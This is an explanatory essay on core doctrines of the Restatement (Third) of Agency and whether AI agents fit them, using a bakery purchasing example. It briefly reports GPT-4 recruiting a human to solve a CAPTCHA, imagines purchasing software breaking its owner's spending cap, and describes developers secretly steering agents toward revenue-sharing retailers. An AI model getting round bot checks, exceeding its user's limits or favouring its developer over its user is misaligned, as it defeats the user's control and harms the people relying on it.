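# Core doctrines of the Restatement (Third) of Agency and their use for AI agents

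## What makes someone an agent, and can an AI system be one?

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* summarises the American common law of agency, the rules judges have developed case by case for acting through other people. These rules let a company sign a contract, or a homeowner sell a house, through somebody else. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, published the Restatement in 2006. Deborah DeMott, a professor at Duke University, drafted it as the Institute's Reporter. The book has found new readers since companies began to sell "AI agents", systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. These readers want to know whether calling such a system an agent brings it under agency law.

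The American Law Institute (2025) writes its Restatements mainly for courts, and aims to set out the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. On its website The ALI Adviser, the Institute acknowledges a tension between repeating existing law and reformulating it, since reformulating the law also changes it a little. A draft becomes the Institute's official position only when both its Council and its members approve it. Even then, a rule in a Restatement is binding only where a court adopts it, and law students learn to treat Restatements as "highly persuasive" but not binding (Balganesh 2022, *Relying on Restatements*). Restatements have had a long time to influence agency law, since the first of the three on the subject dates from 1933 (DeMott and Tan, *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*).

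Each section of the Restatement has a numbered rule, called the "black letter", followed by official explanations, called comments, and Reporter's notes, which list the authorities. The distinction matters here because the famous sentence about computers is in a comment and has rather thin support in the Reporter's notes.

### The definition and its elements

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal shows the agent that she agrees to have the agent act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The section also calls the relationship "fiduciary", which means that the agent has a legal duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) treats these elements as constitutive, so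 a relationship that lacks any of them is not agency.

Suppose Ruth owns a bakery. She hires Omar as her purchasing manager and tells him to keep the storeroom stocked with flour. Omar takes the job and orders from a flour mill.

Ruth's instruction is, in legal terms, a manifestation, meaning words or conduct by which a person shows assent or intention to someone else. A private wish that Omar would buy flour would not qualify. Omar's acceptance was also necessary, since Ruth could not have made him her agent just by announcing it. She has agreed to the arrangement rather than to a list of purchases. DeMott describes a principal's consent as an advance expression of will that stays in the background while the agent deals with others, so Ruth can be bound by an order that she never saw and would now rather not have.

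Omar also acts on Ruth's behalf, which means more than doing her a favour. He represents her, and when he orders flour within his authority, the contract is between Ruth and the mill. He has to interpret her instructions as he reasonably thinks she would want at the moment he acts, rather than decide what would be best for her, as a trustee might.

Control means that Ruth has the right to give Omar further instructions as he works, whether or not she uses it. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 case in which a commercial sponsor had given $8,000 to the operator of a website that published an allegedly defamatory email. The sponsor presumably hoped to benefit from the arrangement, but that was not enough to make the operator its agent, because the sponsor had no right to decide what the operator published. The sponsor was therefore not liable for the publication.

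The fiduciary element is unusual because loyalty is both part of what defines agency and a consequence of it. The parties choose the relationship, and the law then imposes a duty of loyalty on the agent. If Omar owed loyalty to nobody, DeMott would say that he was not an agent.

The mill has also agreed to do something for Ruth, and it also follows her specifications for quantity, grade, and delivery by Thursday. But the mill sells on its own account. Ruth can refuse bad flour, but she has no general right to direct how the mill runs its business. The mill may charge her the highest price she will pay, and it cannot commit her to a contract with anybody else. It is a third party, someone outside the agency relationship whom the agent deals with.

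Writing "the mill is Ruth's agent" into the order form would not by itself make the mill her agent. Under § 1.02, whether a relationship is one of agency depends on the elements in § 1.01, not on the parties' label or trade usage. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). Sponsors of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it on appeal after state officials had declined to, and they described themselves as agents of the state. According to DeMott, the Court found two elements of agency missing, because the sponsors answered to no one about which arguments to make and owed the people of California nothing like a fiduciary duty.

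The point about labels applies to products called "AI agents", especially since neighbouring fields define "agent" differently. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* compares the legal definition with the one given in 1976 by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who described a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and delegates some decisions. Legal agency requires a right of control and a duty of loyalty, which economic agency does not, and it can exist without a contract or delegated decisions. An economist could model the mill as Ruth's agent, since she cannot see what goes into the sacks. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Restatement's introduction denies that "true agency" exists between a corporation's shareholders and its directors, whom economists routinely analyse as principal and agent.

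Computer scientists define "agent" even more broadly. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, borrow a textbook definition under which an agent is anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat.

### An AI agent takes Omar's job

Suppose Omar retires, and Ruth replaces him with an AI agent rented from a software company. She gives it access to the stock records and a payment account, and types in the instruction she once gave Omar. The system checks the storeroom figures, compares prices and orders from the same mill, so hardly anything changes for the mill.

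The legal difficulty begins with the word "person" in § 1.01. Powell summarises the definition in § 1.04(5) as covering four kinds of person: individuals, organisations with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, governmental bodies, and any other entity with that same capacity. Under comment e, what they have in common is the ability to hold legal rights and be subject to legal duties. This excludes animals and inanimate objects. It also excludes computer programs, which under the same comment can be neither principals nor agents. The comment continues, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a tool through which a person acts, as opposed to another person who acts for them.

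In the comment's illustration, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from the neighbourhood store and pays the store afterwards. If the dog goes one day without a new command, the owner still owes for the beer. Seng and Tan explain that the owner buys the beer through the dog, rather than the dog buying it on the owner's behalf. If the software takes the dog's place, Ruth owes for the flour even though no agent is involved.

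DeMott spelled out the same view in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, which she wrote as the Restatement was going to press. She compares an "electronic agent", a program that enters into transactions once someone has launched it, to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic", an errand entirely of the employee's own, but DeMott concludes that a program cannot go on one. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same legal position as if any other tool of hers had broken.

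DeMott could also point to legislation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law on contracting by computer, uses the phrase "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such an agent as a machine and a tool. However, in a passage that Seng and Tan reproduce, the drafters thought it conceivable that programs would come to act autonomously, not just automatically, within the useful life of the Act. They expected that courts might then read the definition accordingly.

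The technology has developed as predicted, but DeMott has not changed her view. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, she calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and says it is the legal agent of neither. According to *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a largely admiring review by Mik (2026), she reasons that agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, and that AI systems are not persons and have no legal capacity. DeMott also warns that borrowing selectively from agency law by analogy may separate its terms from the doctrines that give them meaning. But she accepts that some agency rules, including those on apparent authority, could apply to the people who deploy these tools.

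The earlier article discusses a program that works within fixed constraints, while the later one discusses a program that completes tasks without continuous supervision and adds a second party, the developer. The conclusion is the same in both because it does not depend on how capable the software is.

### The dispute over "at present"

Kolt reads the words "at present" in comment e as a sign that advances in technology could lead to a different rule. Powell, who wants the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons, thinks the rule is open to change for the same reason. On a narrower reading, the qualifier, which is attached to the sentence about instrumentalities, means only that the law's list of persons could change. A legislature can add software to that list at any time, regardless of how capable the software is.

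The Reporter's note behind the comment gives some support to each side. Kolt observes that the note's discussion of computers relies on a single article, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and omits earlier scholars who had argued the other way, such as Leon Wein in 1992 and John Fischer in 1997. According to Powell, Sommer reasons that a programmed machine owes no duties, cannot be sued, has no interests of its own, and lacks volition because it only follows its programming. The first two reasons are facts about legal status, but the last is a claim about technology that was much easier to defend in 2000 than it is now.

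The omission is a fair criticism of the Reporter's note as a survey of the debate. It matters less to the comment as a statement of the law in 2006, because Fischer's claim, in the line that Kolt quotes, is about how the law *should* treat a computer that someone uses as she would use a human agent. The same note also contains a better argument than Sommer's. It cites cases that deny dogs legal personality, next to a passage from the philosopher Charles Taylor on how animals have real purposes, desires and aversions. The test does not seem to measure autonomy, since a dog that fetches beer has ample volition but is still an instrumentality, and a corporation is a person despite having no mind. This counts against Powell's inference that the Restatement sets a threshold of autonomy that machines might one day cross.

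### The case for calling software an agent

The fullest argument on the other side comes from Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. They argue from function that software that concludes contracts for its user has discretion, as an agent does, including discretion to make decisions the principal would have made differently. Matthew Scherer, writing in 2018, adds that agents are already expected under agency law to have intelligence and to depart from instructions, sometimes directly against the principal's wishes. On this view, agency doctrine suits an unpredictable AI system better than it suits a tool such as a typewriter.

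Chopra and White answer the objection about personhood by arguing that agents have never needed full legal capacity. Section 3.05 requires so little that a child who could not bind herself to a contract can bind an adult principal, and they ask why a program could not do the same. Seng and Tan reply that the child must still understand enough to consent to the agency and to perform the act. Under a comment to § 3.05, a child who orders goods through a parent's computer can be the parent's agent, but the computer cannot, because it is not a person.

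This reply is right about the text, though not necessarily about the policy. Chopra and White propose that the law could give software authority without giving it legal personality; they do not claim that software already fits § 1.04(5). A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, supports the change on practical grounds, arguing that legal-agent status would protect both the people who use programs and the people who deal with those programs, and that the present framework protects neither group adequately.

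The dispute depends on how badly the present framework works, and the evidence on that favours the instrumentality view, at least for contracts. Chopra and White complain that courts have reached inconsistent results by asking whether a machine could "consent", citing cases about a coin-operated locker and a bank's night-deposit box. Seng and Tan reread the cases and found that the locker case depended on who had exclusive control of the contents, and the deposit-box case on whether the bank had yet accepted the deposit. In other cases, courts have readily found that contracts were made through machines. A US court did so in 1933 for a coin-operated gas meter. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at badly mistaken prices, over one judge's dissent. So if Ruth's software orders flour, the mill can have a contract with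 Ruth even if the software is not her agent.

The harder question is who bears the loss when the software makes a mistake. Chopra and White separate three cases. Ruth might type 500 sacks when she meant 50 (a specification error), the software might agree to a deal she would have rejected (an induction error), or a bug might produce an order that her settings ruled out (a malfunction error). They argue that the instrumentality view leaves the user primarily liable for all three, while an agency analysis would let the loss from the second and third pass to the company that operates the software. Seng and Tan respond with Chopra and White's own example of bidding on eBay, where buyer, seller and eBay each have their own software. Since eBay builds and runs all of it, eBay bears the loss from malfunctions even if the software is not treated as a legal agent. This reasoning works less well for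 Ruth, because her software and the mill's come from different companies. She would probably have to pay the mill and then pursue her supplier under their contract or in negligence.

One proposed compromise is that the more autonomous a system is, the stronger the case for applying agency law to it. Kolt, who finds the idea in Chopra and White, offers it as a way to reconcile the two camps, but also cites Simon Chesterman's reason for doubting it. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. So if Ruth's software is an agent, she might be able to disown its most extreme purchases, and the mill could sue only the program. If the software is a tool, she can't disown them on that ground. Agency law would therefore be least useful for highly autonomous systems, even though its supporters most want to apply it to them.

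### Which elements fail

Anthony Bellia argued in 2001 that if the law deemed bots to be agents with actual authority, the relationship would be "unrecognizable" as one of principal and agent. Kolt quotes this without Bellia's reasoning, but one can test the claim by setting personhood aside and checking whether software meets the other requirements of § 1.01.

Ruth's side of the bargain is no obstacle. She can show what she wants by typing it as well as by telling Omar. Acting for another holds up too, at least as a description: the system buys flour for the bakery and not for itself. (A strict believer in instrumentalities would say that Ruth is buying through it, but that presupposes the answer.)

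The control requirement is arguably better met here than it was with Omar, since Ruth can cap the account, revoke access or stop the system halfway through an order. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering, particularly client-server architecture, addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the law's discipline of human agents does. But the developer may also have control. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent whose developer can configure it, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. If the software company had made Ruth's system favour certain flour mills in this way, her control would be partly an illusion. Control is also weak evidence of agency on its own, because Ruth has complete control over ordinary tools such as her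 rolling pin.

An AI system first has trouble with the consent requirement. Outward signs of assent satisfy § 1.01, so one could argue that a system consents by printing "I'll take care of it". But when Omar agreed, he took on duties that he could have declined, and § 3.10 allowed him to renounce the role later, whereas the software's statement puts nobody under any duty. Adrian McCullagh likewise concludes, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), that without legal personality a system can neither give legal assent nor take on fiduciary obligations.

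The fiduciary element fails for the same reason, and more plainly. Engineers may be able to build software that reliably favours Ruth's interests and perhaps behaves more loyally than Omar, but a duty of loyalty needs someone who owes it and whom a court can hold to it. Mik goes further and infers from an agent's liability that an agent must have its own assets. That seems too strong, because § 1.01 does not mention assets and Omar would still be Ruth's agent if he were penniless.

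So Bellia looks right about the law as it stands, and the failures all result from AI systems lacking the capacity to bear duties. Powell describes Shawn Bayern's workaround for this, in which a limited liability company has no human members and an autonomous system in charge. The company would be a person under § 1.04(5) and could serve as Ruth's agent, although the software inside it still would not be one. State legislatures could close the loophole by amending their statutes. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the workaround is unnecessary because the law can attribute an AI system's actions to people without making it a person.

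Shruti Rajagopalan's objection is historical. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. If a statute made Ruth's purchasing software a person, the software would satisfy § 1.04(5), but the statute would not give the mill anyone to question about the order.

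## When does an agent's act bind the principal?

While Omar still worked for Ruth, she told him never to spend more than $5,000 on one order, but she did not tell the mill about the cap. He later ordered $8,000 of flour in the bakery's name because he expected prices to rise, and Ruth did not want to pay for it.

Omar may have had the power to bind Ruth to the order even though he had no right to place it. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) distinguishes this power from the right to use it. An agent who binds the principal without the right to do so is liable to her, but she still owes the third party what the contract promises. The mill could try to hold Ruth to the order by showing that Omar had actual or apparent authority, or that she later ratified the order.

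### Actual authority

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way, and this belief fits what she has conveyed to him. Omar must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable, but what the mill believes is irrelevant. Kleinberger reproduces an illustration in which a photographer's business manager understands that the job includes depositing cheques but not making other agreements. The manager endorses a magazine's cheque that has a release of all claims against the magazine printed on the back. The photographer keeps her claims because the manager did not believe that the job included giving them up. Kleinberger adds that the result would be the same even if that belief would have been reasonable.

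Omar's belief must be reasonable when he acts, so Ruth can narrow his authority at any time by telling him. A message he should have read may be enough. In another of Kleinberger's examples, a buyer lets his phone battery run down and misses a text telling him to avoid a certain ship. When he loads the goods onto that ship, he acts without authority.

Under § 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, actual authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver who agrees to take a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense. Lawyers call this implied authority, and it has limits. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that was part of a hospital admission form.

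Section 2.02 also governs how Omar reads his instructions. If he knows what Ruth means by a word, he must use her meaning. Otherwise he must read it as a reasonable person in his position would, bearing in mind his duty of loyalty. In practice, an agent may not exploit a gap in the instructions for his own benefit or somebody else's, a point Kleinberger takes from a comment to § 1.01. If the mill offered Omar a commission, he could not read "keep the storeroom stocked" as permission to fill the corridor as well.

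Omar still had no actual authority to place the $8,000 order. He knew about the cap, so he could not reasonably believe that Ruth wanted him to exceed it, even for a good purchase. He would have a better argument if she had known about several earlier orders above $5,000 and never objected, because a principal's silence about such acts can give an agent actual authority to repeat them.

### Apparent authority

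The mill has a much better case under § 2.03, which depends on the third party's belief. The mill must reasonably believe that Omar had authority to place the order, and that belief must be traceable to something Ruth said or did. In an example from Kleinberger with almost the same facts, an art collector writes to an auction house that a broker will bid for him, then privately tells the broker not to go above $25,000 on any item. The auction house never hears about the limit, so the limit does not reduce the broker's apparent authority.

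Ruth made Omar her purchasing manager, and giving someone a position with customary powers counts as a manifestation, even without a letter. If $8,000 is an ordinary order for a bakery of her size, the mill can hold her to it. She can then claim against Omar, since § 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to stay within his actual authority.

Under the tracing requirement, a stranger cannot bind Ruth just by claiming to act for her. Kleinberger imagines a well-dressed salesman who sells burial insurance with forged brochures. The customer may reasonably believe that he represents the insurer, but the insurer did nothing to cause that belief, so it owes nothing. For the same reason, Omar could not have widened his apparent authority by telling the mill that he could spend whatever he liked.

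The belief must also be reasonable. In *Streetman v. Benchmark Bank* (1994), customers alleged that a loan officer had promised to honour all their overdrafts. They knew that banks have lending limits, and the court held that a reasonably prudent person would not have believed the officer could make that promise. Likewise, a mill that receives an $80,000 flour order from a corner bakery should call to confirm it.

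Kleinberger reasons that when neither the principal nor the third party has done much wrong, the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented the misunderstanding. Ruth could have told the mill about the cap in one line of an email. If she had, the mill could not reasonably have believed that Omar was free to spend $8,000, and she would not owe for the order.

Apparent authority can continue after the agent's job ends. Under § 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. If Ruth dismisses Omar and forgets to tell the mill, he can still bind her to an ordinary order the next morning.

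Estoppel, under § 2.05, can make Ruth liable even when she has made no manifestation. Suppose she learns that a stranger is ordering flour in her name and does nothing. If the mill justifiably relies on the stranger and loses money, Ruth may be liable. The Restatement requires a harmful change of position for estoppel but not for apparent authority, although Kleinberger notes that many courts require one for both.

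### Ratification

If the mill knew about the cap, Ruth owes nothing at first. But suppose the flour arrives anyway, and she bakes with it for two weeks knowing all the facts, including the price and Omar's disobedience. She has then ratified the order, and under § 4.01 it takes effect as if Omar had had actual authority all along. A principal can ratify by saying so or by acting in a way that makes sense only if she has agreed, such as knowingly keeping the benefit.

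To ratify the purchase, Ruth must know the material facts (§ 4.06). If she had used the flour thinking it was a normal $5,000 delivery, she would not have ratified the purchase, and the mill could claim the value of the flour but not the contract price. But if a principal had good reason to investigate and chose not to, a court may treat her as having accepted the risk of not knowing the facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, seems stricter because it requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events.

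The principal must also consent to the particular act. DeMott's *Ratification* discusses *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer secretly settled a client's car-accident claim for $25,000 and took the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that by accepting it he had ratified the settlement. The Colorado court would not conclude this without further fact-finding, because nothing the client had signed indicated that accepting the payment would approve the settlement.

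Ruth cannot keep $5,000 worth of flour under the contract and send the rest back, since this would hold the mill to a bargain it never made. But she can gain by waiting, and DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. If the price of flour rises, Ruth can ratify and insist on the old price, and if it falls, she can decline to ratify. American law gives the mill some protection by letting it withdraw at any time before she ratifies (§ 4.05). She also cannot ratify after a change so drastic that holding the mill to the deal would be unfair. The standard example is a house that burns down the day after an unauthorised agent agrees to sell it. English law does not let the third party withdraw. German law lets the third party demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal.

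Ratification usually clears Omar too. Ruth loses her claim against him for exceeding the cap, unless she ratified only to avoid a bigger loss.

### The same order, placed by software

Omar retires, and the AI system takes over with the $5,000 cap typed into its instructions. It orders $8,000 of flour.

Actual authority fits AI agents worst, because § 2.01 requires someone who holds a belief, and this would be a problem even if a court ignored the fact that software is not a person. A court could apply the objective half of the test by asking how a reasonable buyer would have understood Ruth's typed instructions. But for the subjective half, it is not obvious who would hold the belief. If the system's log contained a line such as "the cap probably excludes bulk discounts", the court would have to decide whether that line records a belief or is only output. A court could drop the subjective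 half for machines, but this would change outcomes. A program in the position of the photographer's manager could then give away claims whenever a reasonable person would have thought it permissible.

Apparent authority fits better because it does not require the actor to consent, be loyal or believe anything. Section 2.03 also refers to "an agent or other actor", which could include a program but more naturally means people who are not agents, such as a broker whom the collector has told not to bid but whom the auction house still expects. Section 3.05 supports this reading, since it provides that any *person* may have the power to affect another's legal relations. A court that applied § 2.03 to Ruth's system would therefore be extending the rule, though only modestly and in a way that DeMott's view leaves room for.

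If a tool can never be an agent, its user may be unable to ratify what it does. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a case about unlawful text-message advertising. The court held that four of the defendants could not have ratified the sender's actions, because the sender was neither their agent nor purporting to be. A fifth defendant did have an agency relationship with the sender, but escaped liability because it did not know of the violation and had no reason to investigate. The user of a tool would seem to be in the same position as the first four. Ruth's lawyer might argue that the software did purport to be an agent if it signed its emails "purchasing agent for the bakery", but that seems a weak basis for a doctrine about people's consent. In practice the gap may not matter much, because a buyer who knowingly keeps and uses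 goods will often have accepted them under ordinary contract law.

### When the order counts as Ruth's own

On the instrumentality view, the mill needs none of these doctrines, since Ruth ordered the flour herself with a tool. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) produces much the same result. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

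Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment includes acts done through an "electronic agent". One of the comment's examples, a computer programmed to issue purchase orders in response to inventory data, is close to Ruth's system. Under § 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

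Ruth could argue that the order was not her act, because the drafters assumed that an electronic agent can perform only within its preset programming, and her system broke its limit. The mill would probably still win, because the drafters also wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, and because sellers would be wary of a buyer who could disown every order that broke a private setting.

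Ruth may therefore be less protected without agency law than with it, as Chesterman's point about extreme purchases suggested. Suppose Omar had agreed to sell the bakery's only delivery van. Purchasing managers do not normally sell vans, so the buyer would struggle to show a reasonable belief that Omar had authority to sell it, and Ruth could refuse to hand it over. But if her software accepts an offer for the van through the bakery's account, the buyer can treat the acceptance as Ruth's.

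She would have to rely on the law of mistake instead, and § 10 of the Act gives her little help. Suppose Ruth herself had typed 800 sacks instead of 80 into the mill's automated website, and the site gave her no chance to correct the error. She could cancel if she told the mill promptly, followed its reasonable instructions for returning the flour and had not benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this rule, but it protects only individuals who make the error themselves. When an electronic agent makes the same error, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws treats it as a system error and leaves it to the other rules.

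One of those rules applies if the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If Ruth followed the procedure and the mill did not, she could escape an order that the mill would have caught by following it. However, § 10 concerns errors in transmission. The drafters' example is a buyer's system that changes an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000. It is unclear whether an order that the software composed by itself contains such an error.

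That leaves the general law of mistake, which lets a party escape a contract if she did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. If the mill knew about the cap, this would help Ruth about as much as agency law would. It would probably also help if the system ordered $800,000 of flour. But a mill that didn't know about the cap would have no reason to suspect a mistake in an $8,000 order at the market price. If the mill also uses software, its staff may not have noticed anything. In *Quoine*, the Singapore case about mispriced cryptocurrency trades, the majority dealt with this problem by asking what the programmer had known.

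### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, and it does not use agency law either. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to book flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The site's chatbot produced a reply inviting customers who had already travelled to apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same site stating that the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt booked at full price, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

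Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot. Rivers calculated that Moffatt should have paid 979.48 Canadian dollars instead of 1,630.36 and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

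Rivers did not ask whether the chatbot had actual or apparent authority to change the refund policy, or whether the airline had made a binding promise. Enforcing a promise of the lower fare would have produced about the same award. The legal basis could matter in another case, because negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore escape liability, whereas apparent authority binds a principal even when it has done nothing wrong. The decision is also a weak precedent because Air Canada relied on its contract terms without filing them and never explained its argument about agents.

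### Letting the mill see the cap

Kolt lists discretionary authority among the main problems that agency law helps to identify in AI agents. Discretionary authority is a problem partly because instructions are always incomplete. Ruth will never think of everything that "keep the storeroom stocked" should rule out, but § 2.02 at least describes how a loyal agent would fill the gaps.

The other difficulty is that third parties cannot see an AI agent's limits. The cap on the bakery's purchasing software is on a settings page that only Ruth can open. The mill can infer roughly what a purchasing manager may do from the job title, but there is no settled custom yet about what a bakery's purchasing software may do.

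*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical remedy that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with" buttons and limited app permissions. An AI agent would carry digital credentials that identify the user and the agent and record what the user has allowed the agent to do. The mill's system could check these credentials before accepting an order. The paper also suggests ways to translate permissions written in ordinary language into settings that a computer can enforce and people can audit.

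If the credential showed a $5,000 cap, the mill could not reasonably believe that the software was authorized to place an $8,000 order, so there would be no apparent authority. If the court treated the software as a tool, the mill would have reason to know that the order was a mistake. Ruth would be better off either way. A credential works well for a dollar limit but less well for an instruction such as "don't overstock", which the mill cannot check. It also creates a new way for Ruth to commit herself, because it would be her own manifestation to the mill. If she carelessly issued a credential for $10,000 and then typed a $5,000 cap into the software, the mill would be entitled to rely on the $10,000 limit.

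## What follows when an agent delegates or learns something?

The job Omar accepted also included arranging deliveries from the mill. He knows little about trucks, so he hires Dana, a freight broker, to organise the deliveries. Dana's legal role determines whether he may do this and whom Ruth can hold responsible if a load goes missing.

### Subagents and other helpers

Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do something the agent has agreed to do for a principal, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to that principal. Dana is a subagent if she takes over this part of Omar's job and accepts direction in doing it. She is then an agent of both Omar and Ruth. If she forgets to book a truck, Omar is responsible to Ruth even though the mistake was Dana's.

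Suppose instead that Ruth had asked Omar to recruit a delivery manager for the bakery. Dana would then be Omar's coagent, meaning that both work for Ruth, and Omar would not be responsible for Dana's mistakes just because he hired her. In an example from Kleinberger, a traveller asks her usual guide, who is busy, to hire someone comparable for her trip to Alaska. She approves the guide he suggests, he tells the new guide, and she becomes the new guide's principal even though the two have never spoken.

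Dana could also be an independent service provider, like the mill. She probably is one if she sells deliveries at her own price and chooses the hauliers as she pleases. According to a comment to § 3.14 that Kolt quotes, these roles are unclear in some common situations, and the same person may move from one to another during a deal.

Whose agent a person is can determine what remedy someone else gets. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott 2003) describes house sales in which the seller's agent offers a share of the commission to any other broker who brings a buyer. The common-law rule in most states treated this second broker as the seller's subagent, so a buyer whom the broker defrauded could undo the sale. The buyer does not have that remedy if the broker is the buyer's own agent.

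Agents generally may not delegate, because the principal chose them in particular. Under section 3.15, Omar can appoint a subagent only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so, and comment c describes two situations in which he can. In the first, he reasonably believes that Ruth consents, based on something she has said or done. In the second, an emergency or other unforeseen circumstance arises, and he cannot reach her and has to act to protect her interests. For example, if a truck full of flour breaks down in a rainstorm while Ruth is on a plane, Omar can hire Dana to rescue it.

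### When software delegates

AI agents delegate too. Kolt mentions AutoGPT, an early AI agent that could start other AI agents to help with its tasks. He also cites an OpenAI report on how researchers used the GPT-4 model to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. Suppose Ruth's purchasing system starts a second program to compare freight prices and hires Dana through an online marketplace.

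Kolt asks when an AI agent should have authority to appoint subagents, and whether it should be able to appoint humans. Comment c gives a usable answer to the first question. Ruth might consent by ticking a box, or by subscribing to a product that she knows hires freight brokers. The emergency exception should rarely apply, because software can message her in a second, though she may be asleep. The comment's test of what the agent "reasonably believes" causes the same problem here as it did for actual authority. As for human subagents, § 3.15 requires a subagent to be a person, so, oddly, Dana could qualify but the price-comparison program could not.

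He also asks whether subagents should report only to the AI agent that appointed them or also to the human principal. For human subagents, § 3.15 implies that they should report to both. Dana is Ruth's agent as well as Omar's, so she has a duty to keep Ruth informed, though in practice she would usually tell Omar and expect him to pass the information on.

Kolt's question about conflicts of interest is harder. A subagent may receive many messages from the AI agent and almost none from the human, and § 3.15 does not rank the two. Section 8.06 helps a little by requiring an agent who acts for two principals in a transaction between them to deal in good faith with each and tell each about the other. One can also infer from the arrangement's purpose that Dana should not help Omar hide a botched order from Ruth, since he has authority over deliveries only to serve her. The inference is even easier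 when software takes Omar's place, because software has no legally protected interests to weigh against Ruth's, although its developer may have some.

All these answers assume a legal agent in the middle, so they fail when software takes that place. An appointing agent must be "responsible to the principal", and software cannot be responsible to anyone. If Dana loses a load, Ruth has no claim against the purchasing system, though she would have had one against Omar. Dana is not strictly a subagent either, because no agent appointed her. A court that regards the system as a tool would probably find that Ruth hired Dana herself, either as her agent or as a service provider. Ruth can then pursue Dana directly, but no second person has to answer for the loss. The price-comparison program is another of Ruth's tools, and would be however many programs stood between them.

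If the software company had agreed to act as the bakery's purchasing agent and used its own system to do the work, Dana could be the company's subagent, and the company would be responsible for her conduct. A supplier that only rents out software has not agreed to act as the bakery's agent.

Kolt quotes a practical warning from Alan Chan and colleagues that each subagent adds a point of failure, and that stopping a harmful AI agent may require stopping its subagents too. If Ruth switches off only the purchasing system, the second program may keep running. Dana will keep booking trucks until somebody tells her to stop.

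### Telling the agent, and the agent finding out

Suppose the mill recalls a batch of flour that is already in Ruth's storeroom and emails Omar a formal notice. The Restatement calls this a notification. DeMott, quoting a draft, describes a notification as a manifestation made in an agreed, legally required or otherwise reasonable form, with the intention of affecting legal rights and duties. If Omar has actual or apparent authority to receive the notice, it is effective against Ruth whether or not he passes it on. So if the contract gives her ten days to return recalled flour, the ten days start even if Omar deletes the email.

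Some agents have no authority to receive messages. Kleinberger gives an example from *Great Expectations*. The lawyer Jaggers hands Pip money from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry back Pip's thanks because he isn't paid to do that. Jaggers seems to be the benefactor's agent for delivering money but not for receiving information.

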